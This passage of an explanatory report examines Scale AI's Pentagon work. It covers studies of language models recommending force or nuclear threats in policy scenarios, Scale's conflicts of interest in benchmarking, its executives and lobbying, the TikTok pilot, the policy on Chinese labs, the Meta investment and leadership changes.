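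Llama 3.1 70B, which Scale shows on its sample Donovan screen, was much more restrained than the smaller 8B version. Defense Llama comes from the same family, but Scale's fine-tuning may have changed its behavior. Jensen and colleagues recommend that each institution test a model against its own needs before using it.

The tested models are now old. The team ran the commercial ones on 13 December 2024, almost two years ago. The conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added only DeepSeek V3.

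A separate study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or strike least often, in 8% of its responses, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Almost all of the eight models' nuclear choices were threats, and each model chose a strike in less than 2% of its responses.

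The models were also inconsistent. All five responses matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two officers asked a model the same question, it might advise only one of them to threaten a nuclear attack.

In the newer study, models chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States (10%) and most often when advising North Korea (31%). In the earlier study, by contrast, models had recommended more force to the United States than to China or Russia. The two studies used different models and covered different kinds of force, so together they give little reason to believe in a lasting bias for or against one country. Some differences between countries may even be appropriate, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

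Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on the nuclear scenarios, so nobody knows whether officers would be more cautious or consistent than the models. The fixed choices also left out options such as consulting allies. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually proposing to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

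### Scale's conflict of interest

These tests should cover software that Scale itself sells to the Pentagon. Scale also sells training data to companies whose models it tests. In its 2024 announcement, Scale named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations that trust it. Meta now owns 49% of Scale.

This gives Scale reasons to make some products look good, and it could do so without leaking any test questions. If the experts who wrote a test also wrote training examples in the same style, a developer that bought those examples would probably get a higher score. There is no public evidence that Scale has done this.

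The published results do not appear to favour Meta. The foreign policy paper put Llama 3.1 8B among the models most likely to recommend force, although the paper came out three months before Meta bought its stake in Scale. After the purchase, Jensen and colleagues reported that Llama 4 chose conventional force more often than any other model in the nuclear study. They released their scenarios and the models' responses, so anyone can check the result.

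Outsiders cannot check DualChem in the same way. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely available tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without getting better at the subject. He is right that keeping the test secret prevents this, but it also requires outsiders to trust Scale's scoring.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon should lead the testing itself because the military knows its classified threats and unusual cases better than any vendor. Companies would still take part, but the Pentagon would set the criteria. The memo calls Scale's 2024 work a pilot and proposes a central collection of benchmarks under CDAO, with tests before the Pentagon awards a contract and throughout a model's use. It also proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10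 million budget for testing and research.

Fenkell responds to concerns about Scale's role by saying that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis" and the policy decisions. For DualChem, CAISSI and other government experts helped choose the scope and the categories of questions. This government involvement is a safeguard, but it does not settle who should write the questions and scoring rules. In the river-crossing example, changing one scoring rule changed the winner, which an official who saw only the final scores would not know.

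Fenkell also said Scale could build similar tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cares about. Scale would gain from that arrangement, while the memo's proposal would move some of the work inside the Pentagon.

The Pentagon may not have enough people to test language models itself or to check Scale's tests. Kane and Chaudhry say it relies on vendors' benchmarks, an approach they call "rent-a-bench." CDAO's Responsible AI Office began improving its testing processes in spring 2026 but then lost staff. Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half in May 2025. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a subcommittee to oversee AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and set up none.

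## The leaders, their decisions and the Meta deal

Alexandr Wang founded Scale and ran it for nine years. In December 2023 he asked Congress to fund labelled data, new AI software and more testing of military AI, all of which Scale sells. He left for Meta in June 2025, and two chief executives have succeeded him. The table gives the known dates for the executives closest to the government business.

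| Executive | Role at Scale | Known dates | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang | Founder and chief executive, later chairman | Chief executive until June 2025; chairman by July 2026 | Meta's chief AI officer |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director and head of strategy | Joined by June 2021 | White House technology posts before and after |
| Mark Valentine | Head of federal | Joined 2021; in post in 2022 | Air Force, Microsoft |
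| John Brennan | General manager, public sector | Joined after Donovan's launch; in post in early 2024 | Army, intelligence agencies |
| Brett McMillen | Head of federal civilian business | Left by December 2024 | Amazon Web Services, C3 AI |
| Dan Tadross | Head of public sector | In post by December 2025 | Marine reservist, Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Kathryn Harris | Head of defense | In post in May 2026 | |
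| Max Fenkell | Head of policy | In post in late 2026 | |
| Jason Droege | Interim chief executive | June 2025 to August 2026 | Previously Scale's chief strategy officer |
| Francis deSouza | Chief executive | Since 10 August 2026 | Google Cloud, Illumina |

### Wang's case for defense work

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where both his parents worked at the national laboratory. He says a trip to China convinced him that Scale should work on defense. In *Written Statement*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI and national security, Wang (2023) dates the trip to 2019 and says he saw China using computer vision "to suppress its population". Jeans and Cai date it to 2018, citing what Wang had told Forbes earlier. Wang toured several technology companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. "You could tell it was for no good," he said of the AI he saw there.

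Three former employees told Jeans and Cai that Wang was also drawn to government contracts because he expected them to be easy money. Another person said the Maven contract, which the Pentagon had asked Scale to bid for, "colored Alex's mind" about what working with the government was like.

Wang told the senators that China was ahead in some parts of the AI race and catching up in others. The Chinese government was on track to spend $14.75 billion on AI in 2023, while President Biden had requested $5.5 billion for 2024. Chinese teams had taken four of the top five places in a contest to find objects in aerial images. Wang said the United States still led in language models, though China had built 130 of them, about 40% of the world's total.

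The contest is his most relevant evidence, because Maven also finds objects in aerial images. The other figures are weaker because a count of models does not measure their quality, and government budgets leave out the private investment that paid for the leading American models.

Wang then asked for specific sums for 2025:

- $500 million for AI-ready datasets across the government, including $300 million for the Pentagon
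- $100 million for testing and evaluation
- $200 million for putting AI into use in each military service

He also wanted a law requiring tests before the Pentagon deploys AI, with stricter tests for riskier uses, and a target of making all the department's data AI-ready within ten years. He complained that the Pentagon starts planning a budget about 18 months before the president publishes it. It had therefore settled its 2024 request before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the request included no money specifically for language models.

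That complaint is fair regardless of who makes it. The sums are harder to judge, because Wang was asking Congress to enlarge a market his own company competed in. Two months later, CDAO hired Scale to develop tests.

Scale also spent $1.95 million on federal lobbying from 2020 to the end of September 2023, an average of $130,000 a quarter, according to disclosures reviewed by Jeans and Cai. That is about 2% of the $90 million that Scale's public federal contracts generated over the same period. The disclosures do not show whether lobbying won any of that money, and they predate the larger agreements of 2025 and 2026.

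Wang had admirers in Washington. CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* records an event where the host introduced him as "a phenomenal leader for our country". Hosts usually praise their guests, and CSIS has worked with Scale on research. Colonel O'Callaghan's praise for the Donovan partnership carries less weight because he reportedly complained afterward.

### The executives who built the government business

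Before joining Scale, Michael Kratsios was the fourth chief technology officer of the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *Michael J.K. Kratsios*, and led work on the first national AI strategy. AIwire's *Former US CTO Michael Kratsios Joins Scale AI* (2021) reports that Scale hired him to speed up AI development "across industries". His job was therefore broader than defense.

Kratsios is back at the White House as director of science and technology policy. In a memo covered by SC Media's *Chinese exploitation of US-made AI models to be quelled, Trump admin pledges*, he said the administration would work with American AI companies against Chinese "distillation", training a model on another model's answers. China's embassy called the accusations "unjustified suppression". The policy protects American model developers, some of which are Scale's customers, but his office does not award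 Pentagon contracts.

Mark Valentine ran the federal team before Brennan. He had spent more than 25 years in the Air Force, partly as a fighter pilot, and then led Microsoft's national security team, according to Scale AI's *Mark Valentine*. Datar's *Mark Valentine* (2022) still listed him as Scale's head of federal a year after he joined. In a statement Scale AI published when he joined, he said he had first met the company when it and Microsoft served the same Pentagon customer. He argued that most suppliers treated AI as an expensive custom product, and that AI should be as easy for an analyst to use as a spreadsheet.

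John Brennan had served in the Army and the intelligence agencies. In a statement on joining Scale, he said he first noticed the company for its analysis of battle damage in Ukraine, and he praised its motto, "why not faster". By early 2024 he was defending Scale against complaints that it had moved too fast in describing Donovan. Scale said its public sector business had grown to more than 100 people by 2023.

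Scale had a separate business for civilian agencies. Brett McMillen ran it until he moved to C3 AI, another AI software company (GovConWire, *Brett McMillen Named C3 AI Federal Group VP*, 2024). He had spent more than a decade at Amazon, where he led cloud sales to the federal government.

Dan Tadross rose through the company. OrangeSlices AI, a site about federal contracting, has listed him as Scale's head of federal delivery and mentions his experience in the Navy and at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CDAO's predecessor. The Washington Times introduced him as head of public sector in December 2025.

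His early views on military planning are on record because he helped run an experiment at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes how students there planned to deter an adversary without going to war. Volunteers from Scale set up a language model called Hermes for the exercise and loaded it with military doctrine, public intelligence and academic work on deterrence.

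Students asked Hermes, for example, what a joint blockade was or how a particular country used its diesel submarines. They also used it to look for economic links and upcoming elections that might affect a plan. It answered questions about doctrine well, but language models of the time were poor at counting and judging distances, skills that matter greatly in planning a blockade. The team recorded the questions and talked to the students informally, but did not compare their plans with those of students working without Hermes. Jensen and Tadross called the results only illustrative.

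They also wanted a version that could read classified plans. Scale launched Donovan on a classified network a month later.

In their article, Jensen and Tadross wrote mainly about the need to teach officers to doubt a model's answers: "Falsification is still a human responsibility." Tadross's later writing is more about keeping officers from slowing the model down. By 2026 he was calling manual review of every piece of data a bottleneck.

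Kathryn Harris, the head of defense, has written mostly about Pentagon purchasing and has made the company's case for the CDAO agreement. Max Fenkell, the head of policy, speaks for Scale on testing and on China.

### TikTok and the policy on Chinese labs

In autumn 2022, Wang saw a chance to sell TikTok insights for its advertisers. The pilot was worth less than $1 million, but he thought a later contract could be far larger, according to Jeans and Cai. Three people with direct knowledge said members of Scale's leadership panicked. Some executives worried that Scale would lose government work because of the deal. President Trump had announced plans to ban TikTok two years earlier, and the government was still reviewing whether the app threatened national security.

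Wang pushed the partnership through anyway. A former member of the federal team said Wang "disregarded our concerns" and told them he had to think about the long-term goals of both sides of the company. Forbes then reported that ByteDance had planned to use the app's location data to monitor American citizens. Scale reconsidered and ended the discussions less than a month after the partnership began.

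Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, told the reporters that any such deal by a defense contractor would be a "bad decision" for security and appearances. He thought Scale had "averted a catastrophe" by backing out. He acknowledged that such deals were tempting because a company might earn ten times as much from ByteDance as from the Pentagon.

Wang replied that "no data or money was ever exchanged with TikTok", and Brennan said Scale had no current contract with the company. Both accounts can be true if Scale agreed to the pilot and cancelled it before starting work. But the executives had objected to making the deal at all, and Wang did not address that objection in his reply.

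Four years later, on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) wrote in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that Scale has a "long-standing policy" of not training models for Chinese labs or selling them data, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. He gave no examples of the business it refused.

The TikTok pilot does not break this policy as Fenkell words it. Scale was going to provide advertising insights, not sell training data, and Wang says no data changed hands. The policy would still permit a similar deal today, because its wording does not cover other services for Chinese companies. The pilot is harder to reconcile with Fenkell's broader claims that supporting national security matters more to Scale than revenue and that the company took its position in its "earliest days". If the reporters' sources are right, Wang chose the revenue in 2022 despite colleagues' objections on security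 grounds.

Outside reporting gives the narrower claim some support. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) lists Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as American data companies that reportedly worked with Chinese labs. Scale is not on the list, though that does not prove it had no such customers. According to Forbes, the six largest Chinese labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies. This figure is only a rough guide because, as the newsletter Roko's Basilisk explains, it came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who relied on estimates by Tencent and ByteDance executives.

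Washington took notice of the sales in the second half of 2026. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, pointed out that the government restricts exports of advanced chips but not training data, although AI developers need both. He argued that the government could stop the sales under existing law. Representative Michael McCaul told the New York Post that a company wanting government business should not also help a Chinese military company build better AI.

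On 20 November, two House committees published a joint report on Chinese AI. Most of their investigation, described in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), concerned American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. But the third finding in the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), includes the statement that American firms are "helping supply the data that trains PRC models". (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

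According to Fenkell, the committees recommended that Congress examine these sales, and Scale welcomes the scrutiny. An examination would be a mild step because it would not ban anything, and the recommendation was a small part of the report. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations, and the ones she described concerned matters such as keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work.

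Scale would benefit from a stricter rule like McCaul's. Mercor gets about 2% of its revenue from Chinese labs and could give that up fairly easily, but AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. If Scale's policy is as Fenkell describes, Scale would lose nothing, while some competitors would have to choose between Chinese customers and the Pentagon.

### The Meta deal

Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in June 2025, which valued the company at more than $29 billion. *Why Meta hired Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Meta received a 49% stake in non-voting shares. Wang left to work on Meta's AI but kept his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege became interim chief executive.

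Non-voting shares normally give an investor a claim on a company's value but no say in electing its directors, so Meta owns almost half of Scale without formally controlling it. Meta also has a personal connection to Scale through Wang. By July 2026 he was chairman of Scale's board, which appoints the chief executive, while his main job was at Meta.

The deal alarmed Scale's other customers, because a lab's orders for training data reveal its plans. If Google ordered thousands of expert answers about tax law, for example, anyone who saw the order could guess what its next model would be good at. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because rival labs feared such leaks. Fenkell later used the same reasoning to argue against selling to China. He wrote that training data shows where American AI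 is heading, and that the companies building it "need to know their work stays on their side".

Scale cut staff in July 2025. That September, Droege told Axios that government would be a focus of the company's move into software. He said Scale had grown "every single month since the deal happened". The company is privately held, so outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

The Pentagon had less reason to worry than Google did, because it does not compete with Meta. The Army and CDAO both signed large agreements with Scale within about three months of the Meta deal. These agreements are evidence that Meta's stake did not deter the Pentagon. They are weaker evidence that Droege's new focus had already produced results, because Scale had worked with both customers for years.

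### Droege's warning about reliability

In May 2026, Droege said AI was often too unreliable for critical work in business, government and the military. "The cost of mistakes in these environments can be high," he said in Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality*. Customers had told him that an AI product might work very well most of the time and then make a huge mistake, which put them off using it at all. He had already called it "preposterous" to think that a company could "drop a model in" and start cutting jobs.

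Droege's remedy was to have engineers work alongside each customer and adapt the software to its tasks. He set it out in "The Reliability Race", a memo to Scale's more than 1,300 employees. Scale itself sells this service, and Droege described the gap between expectations and reality as "an opportunity".

His diagnosis is still believable because it matches the errors independent testers have found in language models. It also applies to Donovan and Thunderforge. When CDAO raised the ceiling of Scale's agreement that month, Tadross told Bloomberg Government the increase was "proof that the department is eager to adopt this technology". Droege's warning is more important because the Pentagon can be eager to adopt AI before it is reliable enough for the department's most critical work.

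### Francis deSouza takes over

Scale's board appointed Francis deSouza on 30 July 2026, and he started on 10 August. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and president of its security products business, according to Scale AI (2026). Before that he ran Illumina, a DNA sequencing company, and held a senior post at the security company Symantec. Droege agreed to help with the transition for several months.

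The Next Web called deSouza "a salesman, not a scientist" and read the appointment as a move toward selling software to large companies. That description omits his two degrees in electrical engineering and computer science and the two companies he founded, which larger ones bought. He told Axios (*Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO*) that the need for data labelling would keep growing, so he does not seem to plan to abandon that older business.

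Scale's announcement mentions no military or intelligence post in deSouza's career, unlike those of Valentine, Brennan and Tadross. In it, Wang said that deSouza understood how to serve governments "at the highest level of trust and reliability". DeSouza said he would get Scale's products into more businesses and governments and show their value through "provable outcomes".

DeSouza arrived as more than a thousand employees of AI labs were calling for slower development. He did not endorse a slowdown, telling Axios that "you have to build responsibility into whatever pace you're going at."
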